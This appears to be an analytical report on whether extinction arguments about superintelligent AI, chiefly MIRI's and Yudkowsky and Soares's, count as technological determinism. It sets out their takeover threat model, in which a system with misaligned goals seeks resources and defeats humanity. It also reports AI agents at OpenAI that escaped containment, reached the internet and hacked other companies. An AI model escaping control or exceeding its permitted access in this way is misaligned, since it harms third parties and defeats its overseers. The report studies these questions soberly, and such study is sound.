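# Technological determinism in arguments that superintelligent AI would end human life

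## The extinction claim and why it is called deterministic

Some AI researchers believe that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with methods like today's, it will kill every human being. The best-known version of the argument is *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), who have studied the dangers of AI for many years. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that sufficiently intelligent AI systems will develop lasting goals of their own, only loosely connected to what developers trained them for, and that humans would easily lose the resulting conflict. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize and oppose the book, still call it the nearest thing to "a canonical case for AI doom".

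*The Problem*, a long introductory essay by MIRI's research staff, likewise says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It says the result would be the same whether the builder were a private company, a military, a liberal democracy or a dictatorship. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term.

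Critics call this technological determinism, the family of claims that technology develops by its own logic, or that it fixes social outcomes, or both.

### Basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that substantially surpasses humans in nearly all mental work, including science, strategy and persuasion. Definitions differ in strength. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. MIRI's definition also includes economic and military capacities. Anyone who defines superintelligence as militarily superior to humanity has assumed part of the conclusion that it would end human life.

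An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's future. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A system can have a goal in this sense without having feelings or wishes. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps working toward a win whatever its opponent does and changes its plan at once when something blocks it. A takeover happens when an AI system or group of systems gains decisive power over people against humans' will. Very roughly, MIRI's staff expect misalignment because developers grow AI systems through training and cannot yet choose or check the goals that result. They expect takeover because resources and control help with almost any goal.

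Critics often use the term "sociotechnical". A sociotechnical account explains outcomes by how technology and social arrangements affect each other. For example, a system that regulators class as low-risk can still do serious harm if people misuse it in a particular setting, and someone who looked only at the software would miss that.

### The charge

Critics who call the extinction argument deterministic mean rather different things by it. The simplest version of the charge is that the argument treats a machine as the cause of history and leaves out institutions, politics and choice.

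Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and asked, among other things, which material, institutional, economic and social conditions the papers discuss on the way to an uncontrollable AI. Almost none discussed any. The papers mostly present AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities simply keep growing, which Bareis and colleagues see as a "technological determinist worldview". The finding is striking but limited, because they ran their search in September 2024, a year before the book came out, and left out books and blogs, where by their own account much of the debate takes place. Leaving out these conditions is also a mistake only if they matter to the outcome. A paper on what a large asteroid would do to the Earth, for example, doesn't need to discuss political institutions. The two sides disagree about whether superintelligence is like an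 asteroid in this respect, and counting omissions cannot settle that disagreement.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev criticize MIRI's essay directly. They compare it with a manifesto for faster technological growth by the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute concerned with the harms AI does now. They call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic" but acknowledge that it leaves a narrow window for political action. They also find determinism in the other two texts, including DAIR's, which openly challenges it. Used this broadly, the term no longer distinguishes the three positions, and if it covers any claim that something will happen unless we act, it also covers most public health warnings.

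Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, extends the charge of determinism to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without a sudden takeover. Accounts of this process do include institutions, but Jedlička objects that all the feedback loops they describe increase risk and that hardly anyone in the scenarios resists.

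Others object to the people making the claim. According to Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the idea comes from "corridors of power" and has little to do with scientific consensus, and the people who warn most loudly about these systems are building them. That may be fair to some company heads, but it fits MIRI badly, since MIRI wants nobody to build such systems. The origin of a claim is also a poor guide to whether it is true.

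In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to the assumption that superintelligence is coming at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism outright and expect institutions to shape the course of AI as they did with earlier technologies.

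### Whether it comes, and what happens then

These critics address two claims that a person can hold separately, though calling both deterministic tends to obscure the difference. The building claim is that superintelligence will come whatever people choose. The outcome claim is that, once it exists, the result will be the same in every relevant social context.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that superintelligence is bound to be built. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, and their publisher's summary has AI ending humanity "unless we change course". On the book's website, *March to Stop Superintelligence* calls for an international treaty banning development and notes that humanity has already backed off from super-large nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous bioweapons.

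Yudkowsky and Soares come much closer to what critics describe when they claim that everyone will die if any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds superintelligence. Critics often omit that this claim is limited to superintelligence built with techniques and understanding like today's. MIRI's staff expect that safer ways of building AI exist in principle, though they think finding them could easily take several generations of researchers.

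Other people combine the two claims differently. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete, takes extinction seriously but denies that human-level AI is inevitable. He is answering what he calls perhaps the most common reply to the danger, that the technology is too useful not to build. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, holds a middle position. Its researchers told Axios, for *First look* (2026), that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and they propose delaying it to 2040. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that companies and governments are rushing ahead recklessly, but is less hopeful that anyone can delay the result. Yudkowsky and Soares, though accused of determinism, are therefore less deterministic than some of their readers about whether superintelligence will be built.

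Running the claims together also muddles the numbers. Let B mean that someone builds superintelligence, and E that it causes human extinction. Then

P(E) = P(B) × P(E | B)

where the last term is the chance of extinction given that someone builds it. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, collected some of the estimates in circulation that September: 10% from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Soares is far gloomier. He puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

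Overall odds like these correspond to P(E). An answer of 10% could come from someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone but that governments will probably prevent it from being built, or from someone who is sure it will be built but thinks it probably won't kill everyone. Only P(E | B) bears on the outcome claim. MIRI's 90% differs from both probabilities because it assumes that governments do not step in. Gunitsky, a political scientist, adds that there are no past cases from which to build a probability distribution, so all such figures express personal confidence. That seems right, and it applies to MIRI's figure as much as to the lower ones.

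### Three points at which society can make a difference

Social context means the laws, institutions, incentives, cultures and choices around a technology. It can affect whether people build a system, how they build it, and how society receives it.

Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People therefore choose twice, once when they invent something and again when they adopt it. This describes firearms and the internet reasonably well, but if MIRI is right, the second choice disappears with superintelligence. MIRI's staff argue that whoever builds an artificial superintelligence (ASI) does not thereby possess it: "the ASI has you". A society would have no later chance to decline the technology, so people would have to make any choice about it before building it.

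MIRI gives politics the most room in the decision to build. *The Problem* ends with a call for a worldwide ban and an "off switch", meaning the systems and infrastructure needed to shut down advanced AI projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents its mix of legal prohibitions and verification as technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but admits that the political will is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on deterrence, in which any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Both proposals make sense only if the building claim is false, or at least if states have some control over the timing.

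The way AI is built includes deadlines, secrecy, budgets and the habits of the people in charge, as well as technical methods. MIRI's argument is more social than its reputation suggests. Its staff give three reasons for expecting AI systems to have the wrong goals: developers grow the systems rather than design them, present methods are poorly suited to instilling goals, and the laboratories and the research community are not taking the problem seriously enough. The third reason concerns organisations. *March to Stop Superintelligence* likewise bases its forecast partly on "institutional conduct". It is harder to say how much MIRI's argument depends on the organisational premise, because MIRI's staff also doubt that a well-funded crash programme would succeed.

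Events in the summer of 2026 illustrate how hard it is to separate technical causes from organisational ones. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), writing a year after the book appeared, recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and worse details came out in August. It is accurate to say both that the agents pursued aims nobody had given them and that the company did not contain its systems and was slow to say so. Anyone who wants to prevent a repetition would need to know to what extent better management alone would have helped.

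The parties disagree most about the third point, the society that the system enters. This includes the strength of institutions, the state of defences, and how far essential services depend on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think such factors largely decide what a technology does. MIRI's staff think a sufficiently capable adversary would find a way round them, much as a strong chess program beats a human whatever opening the human plays.

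### What turns on the answer

If the outcome claim is true for anything like present methods, effort should go into halting development, because no amount of preparation would let a society survive the arrival of superintelligence. If the way superintelligence is built can change the result, technical work on alignment, which tries to direct AI systems at the goals people intend, is very valuable, and so are the rules and incentives under which people do it. If the society that receives superintelligence can change the result, there is a strong case for investing in institutions and resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor make that case, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

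The options also interfere with each other. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not a machine escapes control, and that much alignment work brings catastrophic capabilities closer. If so, funding alignment work can work against a halt. A halt would also depend on institutions, because a worldwide ban would need treaties, inspectors, records of who owns which computer chips and a chain of command for shutting projects down. It is therefore odd to accuse supporters of a ban of forgetting politics, although one may well doubt that a ban will be adopted.

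This report next defines determinism as a test that an argument could pass or fail, then sets out the extinction argument premise by premise. It then examines the three points in order, from the decision to build the system to the society that the system enters. After that, it covers sociotechnical accounts, catastrophes that come about through institutions, and a calculation of how much social context would have to matter.

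## Defining technological determinism so that it can be tested

Most people who call an argument technologically deterministic do not define the term precisely, and the scholars who have tried to define it disagree. A definition helps in judging the extinction argument only if it applies to some claims about technology and not others. The older literature contains most of the elements of such a definition.

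### From Marx to Winner

Discussions of technological determinism usually start with a line Karl Marx wrote in 1847, that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine*, thinks the line is an excellent summary of technological determinism but a rather poor one of Marx's own view. In the long treatment of machinery in *Capital*, MacKenzie finds that social relations shape machines more than machines shape social relations. Stillman, in *Marx Myths and Legends*, also calls Marx's determinism a myth, and notes that readers have found both a hard and a soft version of it in the same texts. In the hard version, a particular set of productive forces directly causes a particular set of laws and political arrangements. The soft version says this happens only "in the last instance", which leaves room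 for many other causes.

The term "technological determinism" apparently comes from the American economist Thorstein Veblen, according to Chandler (1995). Veblen believed that daily work with machines trained people to think in terms of impersonal cause and effect. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went much further in *The Technological Society* (1954), arguing that "technique" now spread by its own logic and that people adapted themselves to it. By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, in offices and armies as well as factories.

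In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) made the idea easier to examine by splitting it into two questions: whether technology develops in a fixed order, and whether a given technology imposes a particular kind of society. These correspond roughly to the building claim and the outcome claim.

Heilbroner thought that technologies develop in a fixed order, so that the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, and nuclear power after electricity. As evidence, he argued that several inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead, and that its general direction has usually seemed predictable. He explained the order by arguing that inventors can use only the knowledge accumulated by their time and need industries capable of making the parts. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy,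 and even Watt and Boulton had trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder. A fixed order would not require anyone to take the next step. Heilbroner limited his argument to societies that want productive technology, and he claimed only that it was plausible.

Heilbroner was more cautious about social effects. A nineteenth-century factory needed workers who came to one place and kept to the machines' timetable, and people to supervise them. But the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been nearer the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He could not say whether capitalists or commissars would run the society of the computer, but he was sure it would have technicians and bureaucrats. This is a good way to argue because comparing two societies with similar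 technology separates what differed between them from what did not.

A decade later, the political theorist Langdon Winner traced the theme of technology out of control through political thought in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He was interested in how people lose control of technical systems without anyone taking it from them. Organisations that run a large system gradually adjust their goals to keep it supplied and in use. He later compared the public to sleepwalkers because people let technologies rearrange their lives without looking closely at what they are accepting. On this view, technology is out of control only as long as people neglect to control it, so its autonomy is very different from a law of nature.

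### Three meanings of the word

In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted the accounts in this literature into three kinds, which he called nomological, normative and unintended-consequences. An extinction argument fits each kind differently.

On a nomological account of technological determinism, the past and the laws of nature allow technology to develop in only one way, and society must adapt accordingly, whatever people believe or want. Yudkowsky and Soares accept only half of this, because they claim that superintelligent AI would end human life if it were built but reject the claim that it must be built.

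In normative accounts, determinism comes from people's values. People come to judge technology only by efficiency or productivity and stop asking political and ethical questions about it, so it seems to run by itself. Ellul's concept of technique fits this description well, as does an AI company that treats being first as sufficient reason to go ahead. A normative account can help explain why companies race, but an extinction argument doesn't need one. MIRI holds that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would be just as deadly if careful people built it slowly and for good reasons. If the normative account is right, people can end the determinism by changing what they value.

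An unintended-consequences account requires only that technologies have effects nobody planned. The extinction argument meets this condition, because misaligned goals are by definition unintended, but so does any complaint about the side effects of a medicine. Bimber thought that only nomological accounts should be called technological determinism. A normative account places the cause in society's values rather than in technology, and people's failure to foresee an effect does not show that technology made it inevitable.

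The extinction argument is therefore not technological determinism by Bimber's standard. This is a fair answer to critics who accuse MIRI of thinking superintelligence is inevitable, but it is less helpful in answering those who object to the claim that superintelligence would end human life if it were built.

### Determinism through competition

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, tried to make the term useful again in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He observed that "technological determinism" is mostly a critic's term, which people use to dismiss claims they dislike. Dafoe instead uses it for claims that put more emphasis than usual on two ideas: that technology develops autonomously, and that it shapes society. A claim can emphasize each idea to a different degree. This definition includes Winner's view that people sleepwalk through technological change,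 technological momentum (the idea that large systems become harder to redirect as they grow), and the strict doctrine that technology determines everything, which hardly anyone holds.

Some of the disagreement about technological determinism is over what "technology" means. If it means only physical devices, the claim that technology by itself reorganises a society is hard to believe. If it also covers techniques and ways of organising people, the claim is much more plausible, but only because a good part of society then counts as technology. The same problem arises with "superintelligence", which could mean a computer program alone or the program together with the data centres, customers and permissions that companies have given it.

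Dafoe's most useful point is that what researchers find depends on the scale at which they look. A historian who follows one invention for ten years will find arguments between engineers, odd decisions by users and several designs that could have won. Someone who compares whole civilisations over centuries will see similar technologies and institutions appearing repeatedly. Both can be right. Scholars who think that social groups construct technology tend to work at the smaller scale and determinists at the larger one, so the two groups often argue about different things.

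Dafoe also proposed a mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Some technologies and ways of organising a society produce more wealth or military power than others. Societies that lack them must copy them or risk conquest or decline. Eventually, the societies that remain look alike, even if none of their members wanted the result.

Japan shows that military competition can push a country to adopt new technology, and that this pressure depends on contact with rivals. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the country restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries and felt little pressure to keep up with European weapons. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a conscript army, railways and a centralised government, and had abolished the samurai's privileges. No Japanese government could have safely ignored modern artillery after 1853, but the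 danger came from other governments that had it.

Technological determinism of this kind is therefore a product of social conditions, namely rivalry and the absence of any authority or agreement that could restrain the rivals. A single government may find that it has no real choice, even though all the governments together have one. Heilbroner had reached a similar view by a different argument. He thought determinism was a problem of one historical period, in which technical change was no longer held back while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". Dafoe treats his mechanism as one case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which the environment selects some arrangements over others. History looks deterministic where war and trade are the main selective pressures, but outcomes can vary a great deal from place to place where local tastes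 and interests matter more.

Competition gives considerable support to the claim that somebody will build superintelligence, since any state or company that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. It gives much less support to the outcome claim, because Dafoe's mechanism works by weeding out societies over many rounds, and on MIRI's account there would be only one round. Showing that the first superintelligence would kill everyone in any society requires a separate argument about what such a system could do.

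### Physics, fate and prediction

Technological determinism differs from causal determinism in physics, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If causal determinism is true, the actions of institutions are fixed too, but those actions could still determine whether a technology is harmless or deadly. So nobody can establish technological determinism by appealing to physics, or refute it by pointing out that quantum events are random.

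Fatalism is the belief that something will happen whatever anyone does. A fatalist about floods sees no point in building a dyke. MIRI's staff are not fatalists in this sense, because they call for a ban. Oldenburg and Papyshev call the MIRI essay "explicitly fatalistic", but the phrase describes its mood better than its logic.

The harder case is a conditional prediction that if someone builds X, Y follows. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher boyd (2024) defines determinism in almost these terms, as the notion that if people do x, a particular outcome y is inevitable. By this definition, promising that social media will connect the world is as deterministic as warning that it will destroy democracy. Covering both is welcome because, as boyd notes, critics of technology are rarely called determinists. But the definition is too broad, since it also covers the correct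 claim that people in a sealed room will suffocate if a machine removes the oxygen.

Instead, boyd recommends thinking in probabilities. A new technology makes some futures more likely and others less likely, as a bridge does for a city or chemotherapy does for a patient, and the size of the effect depends on both the technology and its context. This is good advice, and it still allows confident predictions, because some interventions raise the probability of an outcome to nearly 1 everywhere, while others raise it slightly and only in some places. Comparing an intervention's effect on the probability across contexts shows which kind it is.

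### The context test

The context test holds the technology fixed, varies the social context over a stated range, and checks whether the outcome changes. Let T be the technology, E the outcome, c a particular social context and C the range of contexts under consideration. Then E is context-independent, given T, over the range C if

P(E | T, c) ≥ 1 − ε for every c in C

where ε (epsilon) is a small number that the person applying the test chooses in advance, such as 0.05. In words, once the technology exists, the outcome is at least 95% likely in every context on the list.

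The words "for every" matter because an average can obscure the exception that people most need to know about. Suppose C contains ten equally likely contexts, and E is certain in nine and impossible in the tenth. The average probability of E is 90%, which looks close to determinism, but E fails the test because of the tenth context, the one anyone would choose to live in.

Context can also be irrelevant when the outcome is not nearly certain. If the probability of E were 50% in every context, society would make no difference, but technology would not have fixed the result. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities in the range therefore matters as well as the lowest one. A person who gives extinction a 2% chance whatever society does agrees with MIRI that context hardly matters, but disagrees about how likely extinction is.

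The test is whether a technology is enough to bring about an outcome. Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who answered engineers' claim that the typewriter had brought women into office work by pointing out that Japan had women office workers with hardly any help from typewriters. That is a good objection to the idea that offices needed typewriters before they would employ women, but it doesn't show what happens in countries that do have typewriters. Likewise, the possibility that a pandemic or a nuclear war could wipe out humanity has no bearing on whether superintelligence would.

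The description of T can decide the answer before the test begins. A definition of superintelligence that includes military superiority puts part of E into T. More subtly, the phrase "with anything like present methods" moves part of how people build the system from the context (C) into the technology (T). If T meant superintelligence built by any method, and C included a world that had discovered the safer methods that MIRI's staff think possible, extinction would fail the test on MIRI's own view. MIRI has a reason for this restriction, since present methods are the ones companies are using.

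A successful worldwide ban doesn't belong in C, because T would never exist under it. One can test the building claim by treating T as the outcome and asking whether P(T | c) is close to 1 in every context.

A defender of the outcome claim must show that it holds in every context in C, but a critic needs only one exception. The critic must describe a context within C and give a reason to think that people would survive in it.

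### Choosing the range

The test now depends on the choice of C, and *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward 2006) is a good guide to choosing it. Woodward calls a causal claim sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would stop holding if they were different in various ways. When Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters, the link is fairly insensitive, because the rock would also have broken the bottle a minute later, on a colder day, or at a slightly different speed. Suppose instead that Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. This link is more sensitive, because it depends on Billy's promise and would not have held if he had stayed at home.

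Woodward takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's example, a strong letter of recommendation gets someone a job, so other candidates take jobs elsewhere, people meet different partners, and children are born who eventually die. Their deaths depended on the letter, but countless small changes would have broken the chain. But if you shoot someone at point-blank range, only very remarkable circumstances will save them. In these terms, MIRI thinks that building superintelligence is like the shot, and many of its critics think it is more like the letter.

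One of Woodward's examples shows that whether a trait counts as context-independent depends on the range of conditions considered. A gene produces a certain trait when the average temperature in the first week of an organism's development is between 15°C and 18°C, and different traits at every other temperature the organism can survive. The trait is context-independent over the range from 15°C to 18°C but not over all survivable temperatures, even though the gene is the same in both cases. If temperatures outside the narrow band are common where the organism lives, the wider range is the sensible one, and it is misleading to say simply that the gene causes the trait.

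Woodward thinks people disregard a context when it seems too far-fetched. It can seem so because it is very improbable or because it requires a change in institutions that are normally stable. People also tend to treat adding something to a situation as a bigger change than taking something away. A thick steel barrier in front of the bottle would have stopped Suzy's rock, but hardly anyone would therefore call her throw a sensitive cause.

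This causes trouble with superintelligence. Consider a world that has strong international inspection, hardened infrastructure and many well-tested defensive AI systems, all added to what exists now. To someone who expects superintelligence in three years, these additions look like the steel barrier, while someone who expects it in thirty may regard them as an ordinary result of sensible policy. The two could agree about what would happen in that world and still disagree about whether extinction is context-independent, because only one of them includes that world in C.

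Woodward responds by making the judgement relative to a stated set of changes. People may never agree about whether the steel barrier is far-fetched, but they can agree that the bottle would survive behind it. For the extinction argument, this means testing the outcome claim separately over each range of circumstances. The four kinds of builder that MIRI's essay names, from a private company to a dictatorship, make up one range. The claim may well hold over that range even if it fails over one that includes much better prepared societies.

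Woodward observes that when a causal claim concerns human behaviour, people care especially about whether it would still hold if people made different choices. Economists, for instance, would worry about a generalisation that fails when prices change, but not about one that would fail if customers had brain surgery. By the same reasoning, a context that governments could create in the time available matters for policy even if it is unlikely to arise by itself, and it matters much more than one that nobody could create in time.

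Woodward argues that a process with many steps need not be sensitive, even though each step is a chance for something to go differently. A shooting causes death through a long series of bodily changes, and describing them all does not make it any less reliable. The steps of a plan are a special case, because a planner that meets an obstacle can change the remaining steps, as Stockfish does in chess. If a superintelligence could replan in the same way, many different social contexts might lead to the same end by different routes. This is the best reason for thinking that a process running through companies, governments and markets could be insensitive to them. It depends entirely on how capable the system is, since a planner can work around only the obstacles it has the power to overcome.

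How much an outcome depends on circumstances also depends on how it is described. Woodward notes that "the bottle shatters" is a less sensitive outcome than "the bottle shatters in exactly this way". MIRI's forecast specifies extinction but not the method, so showing that one route to extinction is unlikely does not show that extinction itself is unlikely. The forecast is still quite specific, however. "Humans lose much of their influence" would hold in a wider range of contexts than "every human dies", just as Heilbroner could predict the bureaucrat but not the commissar.

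### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The context test gives a clear result for a question about human extinction that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction. Science Musings (1992) recounts that Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton and to ask Hans Bethe and others to look into it.

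A fire of this kind can spread only if the reactions heat the air faster than the air loses energy. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller concluded that losses to radiation always exceed the gains, even with "rather extravagant assumptions" about how readily nitrogen reacts (quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*). In the worst case, at temperatures no bomb then under consideration could reach, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. They also wrote that more work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

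Suppose the calculations had come out the other way. Then T is a bomb hot enough to start the reaction, E is the death of everyone on Earth, and C can be as wide as anyone likes. The outcome would have been almost completely context-independent. Everyone would have died whether they lived in a democracy or a dictatorship, and whether the crew set off the bomb in anger or as a test. No regulator or emergency service could have helped.

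The decision to explode the bomb, by contrast, depended on a war, on the fear of a German bomb, and on scientists who were willing to raise an awkward question and check the answer. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He thought that people could and should refuse to build the device if the danger was real. A person can therefore believe both that an outcome is wholly independent of society and that society is free to avoid it, as Yudkowsky and Soares do about superintelligence.

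The case also shows that one should answer a claim of this kind by checking whether it is true, as Teller's colleagues did with his claim about nitrogen. Objecting that he had neglected social context would have been irrelevant.

A fire in the atmosphere would spread without anyone's cooperation, whereas a superintelligence would start out on computers that people own and maintain, and would have to act through networks, companies and people who might resist. Konopinski and his colleagues could also compare two measurable rates, but nobody has comparable equations for a contest between humanity and a machine. The atmosphere example therefore shows that a context-independent catastrophe is a coherent idea, but provides no evidence that superintelligence would be one.

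### The stirrup and feudalism

The best-known failure of a determinist argument concerns the stirrup. In 1887 the historian Heinrich Brunner proposed that feudalism grew out of the Franks' adoption of mounted shock warfare, in which a rider charges with a lance and puts the horse's weight behind it. In 1962 Lynn White Jr. added the stirrup to this explanation. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's (2016) summary of his book, White doubted that Muslim invasions were a sufficient reason for the Franks to reorganise their whole society. He dated the stirrup's arrival in western Europe to the time of Charles Martel, in the early eighth century, and concluded that it was the catalyst for the reorganisation.

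According to this argument, the stirrup held the rider in place, so he could strike with a lance without falling off. Armies of such riders beat other armies. But horses, armour and years of training were expensive, so rulers granted land to men who would serve as cavalry in return. Those grants became the basis of feudal society.

*The Great Stirrup Controversy*, a chapter in an online textbook, records that the historian Peter Sawyer soon accused White of "technical determinism", among many other failings. The evidence did more damage to White's argument. Gans (2002), in *The great stirrup controversy*, reports that Bernard Bachrach successfully attacked many of White's and Brunner's basic points in 1970, and that stirrups now seem to have been convenient for mounted shock warfare but not necessary. If riders could charge effectively without stirrups, the causal chain fails at an early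 step.

The thesis would have failed the context test even if that link had held. Chinese and Byzantine cavalry had stirrups before the Franks did, and neither society developed Frankish feudalism as a result. Any effect the stirrup had in Francia also depended on Frankish kings, Church lands and local customs of service, so it was at best what Woodward calls a sensitive cause.

White did not claim otherwise. He wrote in the same book that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter, and Jedlička uses the same image against determinism today. White's claim was about one society at one time. Critics were right to reject it as history, but calling it "determinism" suggests that he had proposed a general law and obscures his actual errors, which were mostly about cavalry tactics and dates.

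### The label as a refutation

The most common error in this debate is to assume that showing an argument is deterministic also shows it is false. Chandler notes that social scientists often use "deterministic" as a term of abuse, and boyd describes the charge against inventors and companies as a shorthand for dismissing their rhetoric as ignorant of history and society. People can face this charge without using the word themselves. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a video by the American senator Bernie Sanders about AI and the working class, in which he never mentions technological determinism. To show that a claim is deterministic under the context test, a critic must show that it predicts the same outcome across some range of contexts. This does not establish whether the prediction is right, as the bomb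 and the stirrup illustrate.

A related mistake is to treat the effects of a belief as evidence about whether it is true. Dotson (2015) points out that scholars of science and technology widely regard technological determinism as undemocratic, because people who think a technology is unavoidable have no reason to debate it. That is a good reason to be careful about saying that superintelligence is inevitable, which may discourage people from trying to stop it. But the risk of discouraging people is not evidence about what superintelligence would do if it were built.

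The label can, however, stand for a serious argument from experience. People have often predicted that a new machine would remake every society in the same way, and closer study has usually found otherwise. MIT Press (1994), introducing the essay collection on determinism *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that historians who look closely at the origins of technologies generally find them to be social products, open to democratic control. That record should lower initial confidence in a new claim of the same type. Dafoe's point about scale limits this argument, because historians who look closely are the ones most likely to find variation. The record also mostly concerns where technologies come from, so it bears more on the building claim than on the outcome claim.

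Anyone who makes the outcome claim about superintelligence still has to explain why it would be an exception. MIRI's staff argue that a stirrup or a steam engine does not pursue goals, so it cannot look for another route when people obstruct it.

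## Setting out the extinction argument premise by premise

The difference between a steam engine and a system that pursues goals is one step in a longer argument. MIRI's essay and Yudkowsky and Soares's book make much the same case, although MIRI's staff wrote the essay independently and put it online some months before the book. Reduced to essentials, the argument has five premises:

1. AI progress does not stop at human ability.
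2. A system that can solve hard problems over long periods will behave as though it has goals, and will keep pursuing them when something gets in the way.
3. Present training methods do not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
4. Whatever its goals, a system can usually achieve them better if it has more resources and nobody interferes with it.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.

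Together, the last four premises imply that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The first premise makes this worth worrying about because it means that AI could become superintelligent.

### No ceiling at human ability

Human brains have limits that computers don't share. MIRI gives the example of the birth canal, which held back the evolution of larger brains because widening it too far makes walking difficult. A company can make a computer larger by connecting more chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI also cites Go, where programs went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

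The premise that AI could surpass human intelligence seems safe, since it is hard to think of a reason why the human brain would be the best possible problem solver. The evidence is weaker on how far AI would surpass people at war or persuasion. A Go program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result each time, while a scientist usually has to wait for an experiment. Fast-switching hardware also doesn't guarantee fast thinking, which depends on how many operations a thought takes as well.

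### Goals as a by-product of competence

MIRI uses "goal-directed behaviour" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. Its staff argue that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing. A team that spends three years building a bridge meets late deliveries, bad weather and mistakes in the drawings, and finishes only if it keeps finding ways round them. A developer who trains a system to complete long tasks will therefore also train it to be persistent, even without intending to. *Book Review*, a long and mostly sympathetic online review, quotes the book's version of this argument, that "wanting is an effective strategy for doing".

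When MIRI's staff wrote their essay, ChatGPT was bad at long projects and did not seem to have goals. They thought these facts were connected, and predicted that AI systems would look more goal-directed as they improved at long tasks. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in 2026 fit that prediction, though one incident cannot establish it.

A system might pursue a task with great persistence and have no aim once it is done. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts systems as planners even if they have objectives only after someone gives them a task. The extinction argument needs goals that outlast the task. *Book Review* points out that people mostly act from habit and only occasionally steer towards a chosen outcome, because steering takes effort. The reviewer still expects a sufficiently advanced mind with plenty of computing power to steer all the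 time.

MIRI also gives a commercial reason: companies want AI that can achieve long-term objectives and are trying to build it. Laws or customers could change that, but not what it takes to carry out a three-year project.

### Why the goals would be the wrong ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is a reply to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself that it ought to treat people well. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the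 memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He developed the thesis further in *Superintelligence* (2014).

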